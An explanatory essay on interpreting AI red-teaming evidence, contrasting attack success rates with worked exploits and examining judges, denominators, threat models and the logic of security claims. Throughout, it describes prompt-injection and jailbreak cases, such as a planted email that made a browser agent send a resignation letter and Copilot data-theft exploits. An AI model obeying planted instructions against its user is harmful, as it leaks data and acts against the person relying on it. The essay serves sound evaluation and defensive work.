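# Attack success rates and worked exploits as evidence of adversarial risk in AI systems

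## What the two kinds of report say

Red teaming is testing an AI system by attacking it. A tester tries to make the system leak data, break its developer's rules or act against the person who relies on it, then reports what happened. These findings reach the public mostly as attack success rates and worked exploits. An attack success rate (ASR) is the share of attack goals, or of attempts, that succeeded in the judgment of a human or automated scorer. A worked exploit demonstrates one attack from start to finish against a specified system and describes its conditions and effect.

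Suppose a company gives an employee an AI agent that reads incoming email, drafts replies and can attach files from a shared drive. Two testers examine it. One reports that 2% of attacks succeeded, and the other writes "this message made it send out a private file" and includes the message. Both can be right about the same agent on the same day. They are making different kinds of claim, rather than giving a calm and an alarming version of the same finding.

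The agent is invented, but similar reports of both kinds have been published. In July 2026 Anthropic published a system card (a developer's account of how it tested a model) for its model Claude Opus 5. On one benchmark of attacks through planted text, an attacker had a 0.2% chance of success with one attempt and a 2.0% chance with fifteen. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes an exploit against the agent in the company's Atlas browser. An automated attacker that OpenAI had trained to look for such failures placed a malicious email in a user's inbox. When the user later asked the agent to draft an out-of-office reply, the agent came across the email, mistook its text for a legitimate instruction and sent the user's chief executive a letter of resignation instead of writing the reply.

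New exploit reports continue to appear. In the same month as Anthropic's rates, Constantin (2026), in *AI agent security*, counted four research teams that had broken AI agents in four ways within ten days. Fadilpašić (2026), in *Hackers build zero-click attacks in Microsoft Copilot*, reported three related methods, together called ReLeak. "Zero-click" means the victim doesn't have to open or press anything.

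### Agents, jailbreaks and prompt injection

A language model is a program that takes in text and produces more text one piece at a time, usually choosing each piece partly at random. Developers first train it on enormous amounts of writing, then train it to follow instructions and refuse certain requests. An agent is a language model connected to tools and run in a loop. When the email agent receives the employee's request, the model writes a command, such as one to open the newest message. Ordinary software carries out the command and adds the text of the message to the model's input. The model then writes its next command, and so on until the task is done. Nobody approves the steps in between unless the designers add that check.

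This loop has a built-in weakness, because the developer's standing instructions, the employee's request and a stranger's email all reach the model as one stream of text. In its taxonomy of attacks on AI systems, the US standards agency NIST (2025) traces many of the vulnerabilities of language-model applications to this lack of separate channels for data and instructions. It compares the flaw to the one behind SQL injection, a decades-old attack in which someone enters database commands into a website field meant for ordinary data.

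Prompt injection exploits the single stream by planting instructions in data that the AI system reads, so that the system serves the attacker instead of its user. The attacker doesn't need access to the agent. A line of hidden text in an email is enough, and Anthropic points out that one text planted on a public web page can reach any agent that reads the page. *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the security company Barracuda found phishing emails built to manipulate both human readers and AI assistants. Such an email is evidence that attackers are attempting prompt injection, but it becomes a worked exploit only when someone shows a named assistant following the instructions.

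A jailbreak is a user's input that gets a model to do something its developer meant it to refuse. For example, an employee might get an email agent to write a convincing scam, in which case the victims are third parties. In prompt injection, an outsider's email might get the agent to forward the employee's files, which makes the employee the victim. A jailbreaker can also read each reply and adjust, while someone who emails a hidden instruction may never learn whether it worked. Usage varies, however. NIST also applies "prompt injection" to some attacks by users, and calls it "indirect" when the instruction is planted in material the model reads.

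### Threat model, goal, attempt and judge

A 2% attack success rate or a worked exploit means little until the tester has described the attacker's goals, knowledge, access and resources. This description is called the threat model.

NIST has terms for the first three, which are the attacker's goals, knowledge and access. The attacker may want to make the system unavailable, corrupt what it does, extract private information or use it for forbidden purposes. The attacker's knowledge can range from everything, including the model's internal parameters (a white-box attack), to almost nothing (a black-box attack). The attacker may be able to control some of the training data, send queries, alter documents and web pages that the model will read, or alter the model itself. The fourth, the attacker's resources, covers money, time and the number of tries. A modest threat model for the email agent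 could assume that an outsider wants a file from the drive, knows the employee's address and the brand of the agent, can send ten emails, and cannot log in to anything.

Testers often choose a stronger attacker than they expect the system to face. In Anthropic's tests of coding agents, an automated attacker got 200 attempts at each scenario and had been tuned on those same scenarios beforehand. Anthropic calls this a deliberately permissive threat model, because real attackers usually do not know the target's set-up and risk detection with each attempt. Results from such a test do not apply unchanged to an outsider who can send only ten emails.

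A goal is one harmful outcome that the attacker tries to bring about. An attempt is one try at a goal, with one attack input and one response from the system. *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), shows how testers turn goals and attempts into scenarios they can run, each with two tasks. The agent gets a legitimate user task, and the data it must read to do that task contains an attack directing it to a malicious injection task. The attack succeeds if the agent completes the injection task. CAISI's injection tasks included sending all of the user's cloud files to an unknown recipient and emailing a suspicious link to everyone the user was due to meet.

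A success rate can differ greatly depending on whether it counts goals or attempts. In Anthropic's coding test, 0.56% of all attempts succeeded against Opus 5 running with extended thinking and without extra safeguards, but at least one attempt succeeded in 13 of the 40 scenarios, about a third. The phrase "2% of attacks succeeded" in the email agent's report could refer to either count, so a careful reader would first ask which one the tester meant.

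A judge, which can be a person, a rule or a second model, must also decide whether an attempt worked. For a stolen file, the judge can be a short program that checks whether the file left the drive. Jailbreaks are harder to score, since a reply may look compliant but contain nothing useful to a criminal. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) therefore distinguish the judge from the success criteria it stands in for. They add that precise criteria can still be bad ones, as with a rule that counts every response containing the word "hibiscus" as undesirable, which would be exact but have nothing to do with safety. A worked exploit needs judging too, but because it is a single case, any reader with the full record can do it.

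### Three claims and their logical form

Let A be the set of all attacks that the threat model allows, and let S(a) = 1 when attack a succeeds and 0 when it fails. A third claim, besides the rate and the exploit, is that the system is secure, which developers would like to say and customers would like to hear.

- A rate is a claim about a population. When someone draws attacks from A according to a stated distribution D, the probability that S(a) = 1 is about 0.02.
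- An exploit is a claim of existence. There is at least one a in A for which S(a) = 1.
- A security claim is universal. For every a in A, S(a) = 0.

The population in the first line is easy to overlook because the tester has only seen a sample. Chouldechova and colleagues explain the difference with a medical trial. If 65% of patients on a new treatment survive three years, against 40% on the old one, those figures describe the people in the trial. Calling the new treatment better is a claim about patients outside the trial, so it requires an inference. Similarly, an ASR of 2% describes what happened in the test, but when it is used to predict future attacks, it is an estimate of a quantity that nobody has observed directly, and the tester has to say what that quantity is. For jailbreaks, Chouldechova and colleagues want testers to state the criteria for success, the distribution from which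 the goals come, and the conditions under which the attacker works.

The same model can have very different attack success rates on different populations of attacks. TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol failed on about 0.05% of the attacks that OpenAI's automated red-teamer delivered directly through chat. When the malicious instructions were in content that an agent processed, the average success rate was 3.77%, about 75 times as high. Kaur (2026) argues in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* that a harm rate depends jointly on the model, the method of attack, the scoring rule, the threat model and the way of sampling, so it is not a property of the model.

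An exploit has no denominator, because the tester with the enclosed message makes no claim about how many other messages would work or how many failed before this one. The message doesn't have to work every time, either. Language models vary from run to run, so the same email might do nothing tomorrow, but it would still be true that it once made the agent send out a private file. The claim does require that the event took place. The resignation letter in OpenAI's post is therefore an existence proof, meaning evidence that at least one successful attack exists. The post also describes an email that gets an agent to forward tax documents, but OpenAI labels that story hypothetical, so it is only an illustration.

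Chouldechova and colleagues make this distinction themselves. They criticise red teaming that produces measurements for comparison, but exempt the kind that serves as an "existence proof", which aims to find examples of bad behaviour and problems that nobody had thought to look for. In their view, not all red teaming can or should produce a measurement.

An attack success rate above zero implies that at least one exploit exists, but one exploit is not enough to calculate a rate. If 2% of 1,000 attempts succeeded, there were twenty successes, and each is a potential exploit, provided that the judge scored it correctly and the tester kept the record.

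The security claim is that no attack allowed by the threat model succeeds, so one genuine exploit within that model refutes it. An attack success rate of zero does not establish the claim, because the rate covers only the attacks that someone ran, and the claim also covers those that nobody has thought of. For systems that behave partly at random, the claim needs a small change, for instance that no allowed attack succeeds with more than some stated tiny probability, but it still covers every allowed attack. Kaur writes of a model being "incapable" of a harmful output "under any elicitation procedure", which has the same universal form without the threat model's limits. Kaur treats this as a separate question from whether the harm rate is high or low, and warns against comparing the evidence for one with the evidence for the other.

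Readers still infer security from a low attack success rate. With its strongest safeguards on, Opus 5 resisted every attack in Anthropic's 129 browser scenarios, at ten attempts per scenario. The Decoder's headline, *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, extended that result to the whole problem, qualified only by "may". Anthropic had been more guarded in November 2025, when it wrote of its browser agent that a 1% rate "still represents meaningful risk" and that no browser agent is immune. OpenAI expects that prompt injection, like scams aimed at people, will probably never be fully solved.

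### The decisions at stake

The difference between the two kinds of report matters because people act on them, for example when a developer decides whether to release a model or an agent. Kaur observes that every major AI laboratory now publishes safety evaluations before deploying a new model and presents them as evidence that the model is safe enough.

A customer deciding whether to buy an AI system may find little to compare. In June 2026 VentureBeat summarized what four developers had published about prompt injection. Anthropic had tested four kinds of use, including coding and browsing. OpenAI had tested one and reported a single score. Google had published no injection benchmark for its Gemini models, and Meta relied on a public suite of 97 agent tasks.

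Whoever deploys an agent has to decide which files it may open and whether it may send an email without asking. NIST is referring to such choices when it writes that evaluations can inform "trust and affordance decisions", where an affordance is something the system is able to do. In the same passage, NIST cautions that current evaluations may underestimate what attackers with more time, resources or luck could achieve. OpenAI advises Atlas users to keep the agent logged out of their accounts when a task does not require access to them.

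Engineers also have to choose which weakness to fix and judge whether the fix has worked. After its automated attacker uncovered the class of attacks that includes the resignation email, OpenAI shipped a retrained model and stronger surrounding safeguards. Regulators have to decide what to demand of developers and whether a developer has met the demand. According to Kaur, they have begun to treat red-team evaluations as their main empirical basis for these decisions.

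## How an attack success rate is calculated

Suppose the tester who reported a 2% attack success rate for the email agent chose fifty goals, such as getting the agent to send out a private file, and wrote twenty attack emails for each. The tester also had to choose the agent's settings: the developer's standing instructions, the tools it could use, any filter on its incoming mail, and the temperature, a number that controls how random the model's choice of words is. The tester then ran the agent on all 1,000 emails and saved its responses. A judge marked twenty of the responses as successful attacks, and 20 divided by 1,000 is 2%. If those twenty successes were spread across eight goals, the tester could also have accurately reported that attacks succeeded on 16% of the goals.

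A different choice at any step can change the percentage even when the model stays the same. *COPEX* (Birhan, Rostamzadeh and colleagues, 2026) gives an example for the settings. It tested models as agents connected to outside tools through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for such connections. One experiment ran eight types of attack against four models. On average, 80.6% of attempts succeeded when nothing screened the agents' inputs, and 41.2% succeeded when a second model screened both the user's request and the material coming from the tools. One of the eight attacks redirects network traffic at a level the model never sees. It succeeded every time, with or without screening, so it added 12.5 points to every model's average although no model could have resisted it.

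### What the rate estimates

Chouldechova and colleagues treat an attack success rate as a measurement, much as social scientists treat a score for democracy or intelligence, and ask what it is a measurement of. In their framework the answer depends on the success criteria, s, which define the responses that really are undesirable; on the goal distribution, D, which specifies the goals attackers pursue and how often each comes up; and on the conditions, C, which cover the method of attack and what the attacker knows, can do and can spend. Together these define a true rate. Let a now stand for that rate:

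a = probability that s(R, P) = 1

Here P is a goal drawn at random from D, and R is the system's response when someone attacks it with that goal under conditions C.

The criteria s stand for the verdict of a perfect expert, which is why Chouldechova and colleagues call them an "oracle". A real tester has a judge, J, in place of the oracle and a list of n goals in place of the whole distribution. With one attempt per goal, the reported rate is

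ASR = [J(R₁, P₁) + J(R₂, P₂) + … + J(Rₙ, Pₙ)] / n

where J is 1 for a response that the judge marks as a success and 0 otherwise.

Chouldechova and colleagues say that comparing two attack success rates (ASRs) requires conceptual coherence, meaning that the true rates are worth comparing. Medical researchers wouldn't compare two-year survival on a new drug with three-year survival on an old one, but red teamers have made similar comparisons. Huang and colleagues (2023) reported 89% for their own jailbreaking method and 31% for an older one, but their method could pick the most promising of 392 responses to each request, while the older method got a single response. Other mismatches are harder to spot because every result is called an ASR. Testers may score an attack on the same prompts they tuned it on or on fresh ones, and they may write a new attack for each goal or reuse one template for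 all of them.

The other requirement is measurement validity, which means that each reported rate has to be a good measure of its own true rate. This depends on how well the list of goals represents D and how closely J agrees with s. If either is poor, a larger test only gives a more precise estimate of the wrong quantity. Repeating an identical procedure doesn't guarantee validity either. If a developer has trained the new version of a model on the test prompts, the unchanged test no longer measures what it measured before.

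Readers often cannot check how an attack success rate (ASR) was calculated. Chouldechova and colleagues reviewed the literature and found that papers frequently left the definition of ASR ambiguous and omitted its computation from their released code.

### Test prompts that break no policy

A list of goals can fail to represent D by containing requests that aren't harmful. Chouldechova and colleagues examined 160 test prompts that Chu and colleagues (2024) had written for a large comparison of jailbreaks. Chu and colleagues wrote ten prompts for each of sixteen categories, which they drew from the usage policies of Google, OpenAI, Meta, Amazon and Microsoft.

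Even with no jailbreak, the prompts were counted as successful attacks 31% of the time against Llama 2 7B and 52% of the time against Vicuna 7B, both small open models. In some categories the rate was between 80% and 94%. Rates this high could mean that the models were very unsafe or that the prompts asked for things a model may provide. Chouldechova and colleagues read the prompts and found many of the second kind. Under "Adult Content", for example, one asked for tips on using adult dating apps and another asked how adult websites charge their subscribers.

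They then compared all ten prompts in the "Political Activities" category with the OpenAI policy that was probably in force at the time. Complying with one prompt would have clearly violated the policy, seven were borderline, and two were clearly allowed. Many of the borderline prompts began with "Can you", so a model could truthfully answer "yes" without doing the task. Chu and colleagues had presented success rates above 80% in this category for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 as a failure to enforce OpenAI's explicit ban, but a model that refused the one clear violation and answered the other nine prompts would score 90% without clearly breaking the policy. Llama 3 did refuse that prompt.

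The count covers only one category, so the share of harmless prompts in the other fifteen is unknown. It still undermines the conclusion about political content, and the high scores without a jailbreak suggest that other categories contain harmless prompts too.

The mix of goals affects the success rate even when every goal is plainly harmful. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) used fifty requests from a standard collection, after earlier researchers had removed near-duplicates. Three of the fifty still concern breaking into government databases, and three concern making a bomb. These two subjects therefore carry 12% of the weight in any success rate calculated on this list, which is unlikely to match their share of what real attackers want.

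### How a judge's errors change the rate

Suppose the goals are sound and only the judge is imperfect. Two numbers describe its errors. The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of real successes that the judge marks as successes. The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of real failures that the judge marks as successes.

A response can enter the success count by either of two routes. With probability a it is a real success, and the judge then marks it correctly with probability TPR. With probability 1 − a it is a real failure, and the judge then marks it wrongly with probability FPR. Adding the two routes gives the rate that the tester should expect to report:

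expected ASR = TPR × a + FPR × (1 − a)

Chouldechova and colleagues use this formula to show how two equally weak systems can appear to differ. Suppose a = 0.5 for both, so that 50 of every 100 responses are real successes. For the first system, the judge has a TPR of 0.9 and an FPR of 0.3. It marks 45 real successes and 15 real failures as successful, for a reported rate of 60%. For the second, it has a TPR of 0.76 and an FPR of 0.16, so it marks 38 real successes and 8 real failures as successful, for a reported rate of 46%. The judge is right about 80 of the 100 responses in both cases. The same gap would appear if two judges with these error rates scored a single system. A judge's accuracy is therefore not enough to determine its effect on the reported rate, which also depends on how many of its errors are false positives and how many are false negatives.

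False positives matter more as real successes become rarer. With a = 0.01, a TPR of 0.9 and an FPR of 0.05, the expected reported rate is 0.009 + 0.0495, or about 5.9%. That is nearly six times the true rate, and about 85% of the reported successes are false alarms. A system that never failed would still score 5%. This is a serious problem for anyone using an imperfect judge to show that a system fails less than 1% of the time.

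A tester who knows both error rates can run the formula backwards:

a = (ASR − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

The correction then returns both the 60% and the 46% to 50%. The error rates are hard to know because estimating them requires reliable labels for a sample of the same responses. If a judge's TPR equals its FPR, its verdicts carry no information and cannot be corrected.

The error rates also have to be measured on the system and attack being evaluated, since they vary with both. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a case from Andriushchenko and colleagues (2024), who scored their jailbreak with two judges. A rule-based judge gave success rates of 24% against Claude Haiku and 40% against Claude 3.5 Sonnet. A ChatGPT judge gave 64% and 36%, so Haiku, which had looked safer, now looked much weaker. Attacks that append meaningless strings of characters may also make the model produce garbled text that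 a judge mistakes for compliance.

A judge's false positives inflate the attack success rate more when an attack searches through many responses. Nguyen and colleagues calculate that if a judge wrongly passes 1% of failures and gets fifty independent chances per goal, it will mark about 39.5% of goals as reached even when no attack has worked.

### How far real judges disagree

Nguyen and colleagues measured how much the choice of judge matters. They ran eight jailbreaking methods against three small models that anyone can download, using the fifty requests described above, for a total of 150 cases per method. Three judges scored the results. The first, keyword matching, counted a response as a success if it contained none of a list of refusal phrases. The second was a classifier trained on human preferences between responses. The third was a larger language model, Qwen3-30B, given written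 instructions to check whether the response refused and how specific and convincing it was.

| Attack method | Keyword matching | Trained classifier | Qwen3 with instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation into less common languages | 96.0% | 62.7% | 2.7% |
| Nested fiction ("DeepInception") | 66.0% | 0% | 37.3% |
| Persuasive rewording | 62.0% | 6.7% | 52.7% |
| Mean of all eight methods | 68.3% | 20.0% | 26.8% |

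Translation had the highest success rate of the eight methods under two judges and the lowest under the third. Part of the reason is that 31 of the fifty final responses reviewed from one model simply translated the request back into English. Such a response contains no refusal, so keyword matching counts it as a success, but it doesn't answer the request.

DeepInception, which wraps the request in layers of science fiction, had a success rate of 0% when judged by the classifier and 37.3% when judged by Qwen3. This method produced only one response per request, so the gap cannot come from the judges choosing different responses to score. Neither judge was always stricter, since the classifier gave translation a much higher success rate than Qwen3 did. Without human labels for the individual responses, the experiment cannot show which judge was wrong. The judges may also have used different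 criteria for success.

Commercial and open-source testing tools are subject to the same uncertainty. In *When Scanners Lie*, Erez, Hofman and colleagues (2026) studied Garak, a popular program that attacks a model automatically and reports a success rate for each category of attack. They collected about 23,000 responses from three models and had Grok-4.1 judge them alongside Garak's built-in judges, most of which follow fixed rules. Grok and Garak's judges disagreed on more than 5% of responses in 22 of 25 categories, and on more than half in six. GPT-5.2 supplied reference verdicts for those 22 categories. Garak's judges matched the reference 72% of the time and Grok 89%, although the fixed rules did better than Grok in four categories. Changing the judge could raise or lower a reported rate by as much as 33 percentage points. The study's weak point is its reference verdicts, which Erez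 and colleagues checked against one human annotator on 200 responses, finding 93% agreement.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) provides human labels on a larger scale. Researchers ran five attack methods against four open models and gathered 6,642 human verdicts. They then tested four automatic judges on a sample with equal numbers of harmful and harmless responses, so guessing would be right half the time. One widely used judge was right 45% of the time on one model's responses to unaltered requests and 58% of the time on another's. The errors also distorted the ranking of attacks. A method called best-of-N sends many slightly altered copies of a request and keeps the response that a judge rates most harmful. In one comparison, it had the highest success rate of all the attacks before the researchers corrected for false alarms, and the lowest afterward.

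"Coin flip" overstates how bad these judges are in ordinary use. The researchers asked for human labels only on responses that another automatic judge had already flagged as harmful, which leaves out the plain refusals that almost any judge gets right. The same choice means that their correction removes false alarms but cannot restore successes that the first judge missed. Yet the flagged responses are precisely the ones that make up a success rate, and in this sample most were false alarms. By the paper's counts, humans found 1,437 of the 6,642 harmful, or about 22%. (The paper prints 78%, apparently because it has swapped two percentages.)

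Agents should be easier to judge, since software can often check what they did. Birhan and colleagues ran six types of attack under matched conditions and scored them in two ways. The average success rate was 76.7% when software checked the agent's recorded actions and 83.3% when a language model read the record. The difference was eight trials out of 120, and for two of the four models it was a single trial. It may reflect different definitions of success more than error, because the software checked for one specific event while the language model judged whether the attacker had got what they wanted. For outcomes that no simple check could settle, two language models agreed on 84.2% of 1,892 trials. That agreement is much higher than among judges of jailbreaks, but still too low to support a claim about differences of a few percentage points.

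### What goes into the denominator

Once the attacks have been judged, the tester has to decide what to divide the number of successes by. Two public competitions organised by Gray Swan AI, a company that tests AI systems, show how much this choice affects the rate.

*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes the earlier competition. Participants sent 1.8 million prompt-injection attacks to 22 AI agents in 44 scenarios. Over 60,000 of the attacks, a little over 3%, got an agent to break a policy, for example by giving access to data without authorisation. The organisers then built a benchmark from the successful attacks. They applied a stricter judge, kept up to five strong attacks for each combination of model and forbidden behaviour, and ran the resulting 4,700 attacks against 19 models. After roughly 10 to 100 queries per behaviour, most agents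 had failed on nearly all of the 44 behaviours.

The same competition supports both "about 3%" and "nearly 100%", but the difference is not a thirtyfold rise in attack success, because the two figures measure different things. The first is the share of all attack attempts that succeeded. The second is the share of behaviours on which an agent failed at least once, and it comes from a benchmark that contains only attacks that had already worked on some model, without the failed experiments that filled the original denominator.

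The later competition makes it possible to separate these effects. In *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) report that 464 participants competed for $40,000 in prizes by placing prompt injections in emails, files and web pages. They made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models, and 8,648 succeeded. The attack success rate ranged from 0.5% against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro.

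Afterwards the organisers reran 2,679 of the successful attacks against all the models, again counting each attempt. The success rate rose from 8.5% to 45% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 0.5% to 2.5% for Opus 4.5. Both rates were about five times as high purely because the rerun left out the failed attempts. Gemini had been the weakest model in the competition by a wide margin, but two others did worse on the rerun. The mix of attacks affects these results too, because the collection includes 344 that had worked on Gemini and only 44 that had worked on Opus.

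The rate also depends on what counts as an attempt. In the 2026 competition, participants could try an attack, look at the agent's response and then decide whether to submit it for judging. Dziemian and colleagues divided the 8,648 successes by all 271,588 tries, which gives 3.2%. Dividing by only the 67,634 tries that participants submitted gives 12.8%. Using the lower figure means assuming that all the unsubmitted tries failed, although no judge looked at them. Most probably did fail, since people competing for money would submit an attack that seemed to have worked. The organisers did not count resending the same text against the same model and scenario as a new attempt.

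The definition of success affected the numerator just as much. In most scenarios the agent had to carry out the harmful action and give no sign of it in its final message to the user. Gemini took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, and roughly half of those also met the conditions on the final message. A company that cares about stolen files, whether or not the user notices, would want the 16%. The requirement lowered Opus's rate proportionally more, because only about a quarter of its harmful actions met the conditions. If harmful actions alone counted, Opus's rate would rise to around 2%, and Gemini's rate would be about eight times as high instead of seventeen times.

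The calculation also needs a rule for trials that break down. In the main experiment of Birhan and colleagues, 25 of 3,375 trials ended in a technical error before the agent did anything, and the researchers counted these as failed attacks. Leaving them out would raise the average success rate of 64.4% by about half a percentage point. The effect is small here, but in a test with an unreliable connection, counting errors as failed attacks could make a model look robust just because it was often unavailable.

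### Effort that participants allocate themselves

Participants in the 2026 Gray Swan competition decided how many times to attempt each goal, whereas in a laboratory test the researcher decides. This limits what readers can conclude from the competition's attack success rates.

An overall success rate is a weighted average. If r₁, r₂ and so on are the success rates in the different scenarios, and w₁, w₂ and so on are the shares of all attempts that went to each, then

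overall rate = w₁ × r₁ + w₂ × r₂ + …

Suppose a model is tested on an easy scenario, where 10% of attempts succeed, and a hard one, where 1% do. If participants spend four fifths of their attempts on the easy scenario, the model's overall rate is 8.2%. If they spend four fifths on the hard one, it is 2.8%, even though the model is the same. In the terms of Chouldechova and colleagues, the participants have drawn their goals from a distribution that nobody specified, and that distribution may differ from one model to the next.

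Success also affects what people try next, which can change the rate. Someone who fails 99 times and then finds an attack that works has a rate of 1%. If they then send 100 variations of it and half succeed, their overall rate rises to over 25%. Dziemian and colleagues saw successes against several models begin to climb faster after a few thousand attempts, and suggest that participants had found effective strategies and were reusing them. In the later collection, one person submitted all 63 attacks that use a template presenting the agent's surroundings as a simulation. The template worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models.

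The top fifty participants account for about 88% of the activity, so the rates largely reflect what those fifty chose to try. That concentration is also a reason to distrust narrow margins of error. For scenarios in which agents used tools, Dziemian and colleagues give a success rate of 4.82%, with a 95% confidence interval from 4.68% to 4.96%. An interval that narrow makes sense if every attempt was an independent draw from some population, but it does not account for how the rate might have differed with a different fifty participants.

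As precautions, the organisers hid the models' names and randomised which model each participant saw first. Most models attracted between 130 and 160 people, models with more attackers did not have systematically higher rates, and the order of the models stayed fairly stable throughout. Dziemian and colleagues conclude that the differences reflect the models rather than uneven attention. This is convincing for the largest differences, since the choice of scenarios alone seems unlikely to produce a seventeenfold gap. It is less convincing for small ones, such as 1.0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 against 1.3% for Claude Haiku 4.5, because the best attackers may have spent more hours on one model than another even if each drew 150 people. The models also did not all face the same tasks, since three could not process images and skipped the scenarios that required it, and GPT-5.1 joined only for the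 final wave.

Fixing the allocation in advance removes this problem. Birhan and colleagues ran the same 375 trials on each of nine models, using 25 types of attack, five versions of each and three runs per version. The models' attack success rates, from 44.3% for Claude Opus 4.7 to 81.6% for Grok 4.3, are therefore based on equal effort. However, someone still has to choose how to weight the attacks, and a fixed list misses the inventive attacks that make an open competition useful.

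Dziemian and colleagues warn against reading their absolute rates as measures of security in real use. They describe the rates as an upper bound on how vulnerable the agents are to a single planted message, because participants could see the whole conversation and knew exactly which action they had to trigger, which real attackers usually don't. The organisers had also asked for the developers' additional filters to be switched off. But "upper bound" is too strong, because the denominator includes every beginner's failed experiment, and an attacker who arrived with only proven attacks would succeed more often. Attacks on Gemini 2.5 Pro succeeded in 8.5% of attempts in the competition and 45% of those in the rerun, in the same scenarios.

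## What one worked exploit proves

If the threat model allows the message that made the email agent send out a private file, that message disproves the security claim for that version of the agent, and no later test can change that. Proving the claim by testing would be much harder. Even if the attacker could send only one email of twenty words, drawn from a vocabulary of 10,000, there would be 10⁸⁰ possible emails. Most would be gibberish, but a billion failed attempts would leave nearly all the meaningful ones untried.

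### Why testing can refute security but not prove it

Herley (2016), in *Unfalsifiability of security claims*, built a general argument on this asymmetry. People who protect a bank account or a computer want to avoid bad outcomes indefinitely, so the claim that an attacker will guess a certain six-character password has no deadline. A successful guess would prove the claim, but the absence of one can't disprove it, because the guess may still come. Herley had used a password of six lowercase letters at a major online retailer for fifteen years without incident, and even that doesn't establish that the password was secure.

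Observation can therefore prove that a system is insecure, but never that it is secure. Defining "secure" to mean that a bad outcome *cannot* happen, rather than that it *will not*, doesn't change this, because nobody can observe that something is impossible. Mathematical proofs of security don't settle the matter either, because they depend on assumptions about the attacker. A claim with a deadline can be checked. The owner of the email agent could claim that no outsider would steal a file through it before March, and in March the owner would know whether that was true, provided that a theft would leave a trace. But the owner would know only what attackers had done, and perhaps none of them had tried.

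Herley also distinguishes the claim that a safeguard is sufficient for security from the claim that it is necessary. If a vendor says that its filter is enough to stop malicious emails, one that gets through disproves the claim. Disproving the claim that nobody is safe without the filter would require finding a secure system that lacks it, and no observation can show that a system is secure. New attacks can therefore justify adding a safeguard, but by Herley's argument no observation can justify dropping one, so useless safeguards accumulate.

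Refuting a claim is harder in practice than in logic because, as Herley and van Oorschot concede in *Science, Security, and the Elusive Goal of Security as a Scientific Pursuit*, people can disagree about what counts as falsifying it. One of their examples is the claim that no true Scotsman puts sugar in his porridge, which can't be refuted until someone defines "true". A developer can protect a security claim in the same way, by deciding after an exploit appears that the attacker had too much access for it to count. This is a good reason to write down the threat model before the test.

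In *Guarantees in Security*, Böhme (2024) agrees that nobody can guarantee the security of a real system, but is more hopeful. Böhme proposes a loop in which researchers find an attack that succeeds despite the current protections, repair both the system and the method that should have caught the flaw, and then look for the next attack. At one Pwn2Own hacking contest, for example, a single contestant, Manfred Paul, broke Chrome, Firefox, Safari and Edge, and the browsers' makers have since fixed all four flaws. Böhme compares security tools to a fishing net, which is worth mending even though it always lets some fish through.

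The loop makes good use of each exploit, but when the next search finds nothing, the company can't use the loop to judge how safe the system is and needs a probability instead.

### What a failed search is worth

A failed search for a flaw is evidence of security, though not proof. Its weight depends on how likely the flaw was before the search and how often the team would have found it if it existed.

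Suppose a company thinks there is a 90% chance that its email agent has a flaw that would let an outsider steal a file. It hires a red team that would find such a flaw 60% of the time. Among 100 companies in this position, 90 would have an agent with the flaw, and their red teams would find it in 54 cases and miss it in 36. The other ten teams would also find nothing, because their agents don't have the flaw. Of the 46 teams that found nothing, 36 would have tested an agent with the flaw. A red team's failure to find the flaw therefore lowers its probability only from 90% to 36/46, or about 78%.

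This is Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence. If p is the probability beforehand and d is the chance that the team would detect the flaw, then

probability of a flaw after finding nothing = p(1 − d) / [p(1 − d) + (1 − p)]

The company starts with odds of 9 to 1 in favour of a flaw, and each failed search multiplies the odds by 1 − d, here 0.4. One failed search lowers them to 3.6 to 1, or the 78% above. A second lowers them to 1.44 to 1, or 59%, and it takes eight in total to bring the probability below 1%. A single genuine exploit would have raised the probability to 100%.

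Those eight searches have to be independent, meaning that one team's failure doesn't make the next team's failure more likely. Teams that run the same attack software will tend to miss the same flaws, so later searches with that software add very little evidence.

The 60% is also hard to justify, because a clean report doesn't show what the team overlooked. A company could estimate it by having the team test an older product with a known flaw that the team hasn't heard of. Competition results are a rougher guide. In the 2026 Gray Swan competition, 0.5% of attempts against Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded. If each attempt independently had that chance of success, a team that stopped after 100 attempts would find nothing about 61% of the time. Its clean report would lower a 90% suspicion only to about 85%.

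Dziemian and colleagues found that successful attacks rose roughly in line with attempts on every model in the competition, with no levelling off. Some successes reused earlier ideas, so the total isn't a count of separate flaws. But the steady rise suggests that participants stopped because the competition ended, not because they were running out of attacks.

The starting probability also matters. Böhme argues that people must assume any sufficiently large software system contains exploitable flaws. Someone who takes that to mean a 99% probability would still put it at about 97.5% after the red team's clean report. Asking whether a large system has any flaw is therefore not much use. The company learns more by asking whether this attacker, with this access, could reach this goal, because the answer to that is uncertain.

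### What an exploit report has to contain

When a search succeeds, the company knows that an attack exists, but it still has to decide what to do about it. A usable exploit report needs much the same information as a usable success rate, in the form of six facts about the single case:

- **System and version.** The report should identify the product, the underlying model, the settings, the active safeguards and the date. Otherwise a customer can't tell whether the finding applies to the product now on sale.
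- **The attacker's access.** Anyone in the world can send an email, whereas only an insider can edit a company's internal documents.
- **What the victim has to do.** Varonis' *SearchLeak* (2026) describes a theft of data from Microsoft 365 Copilot, a workplace assistant, that required one click. That may sound like a useful barrier, but The Next Web points out that the link led to a genuine microsoft.com address, which ordinary link filters were unlikely to flag.
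- **Reproducibility.** Readers need to know how often the attack worked when the finders repeated it, and whether anyone else has managed it. An attack that works once in a thousand tries calls for a different response from one that works every time.
- **The end effect.** A file that reaches the attacker's server is a more serious result than a model's written promise to send one.
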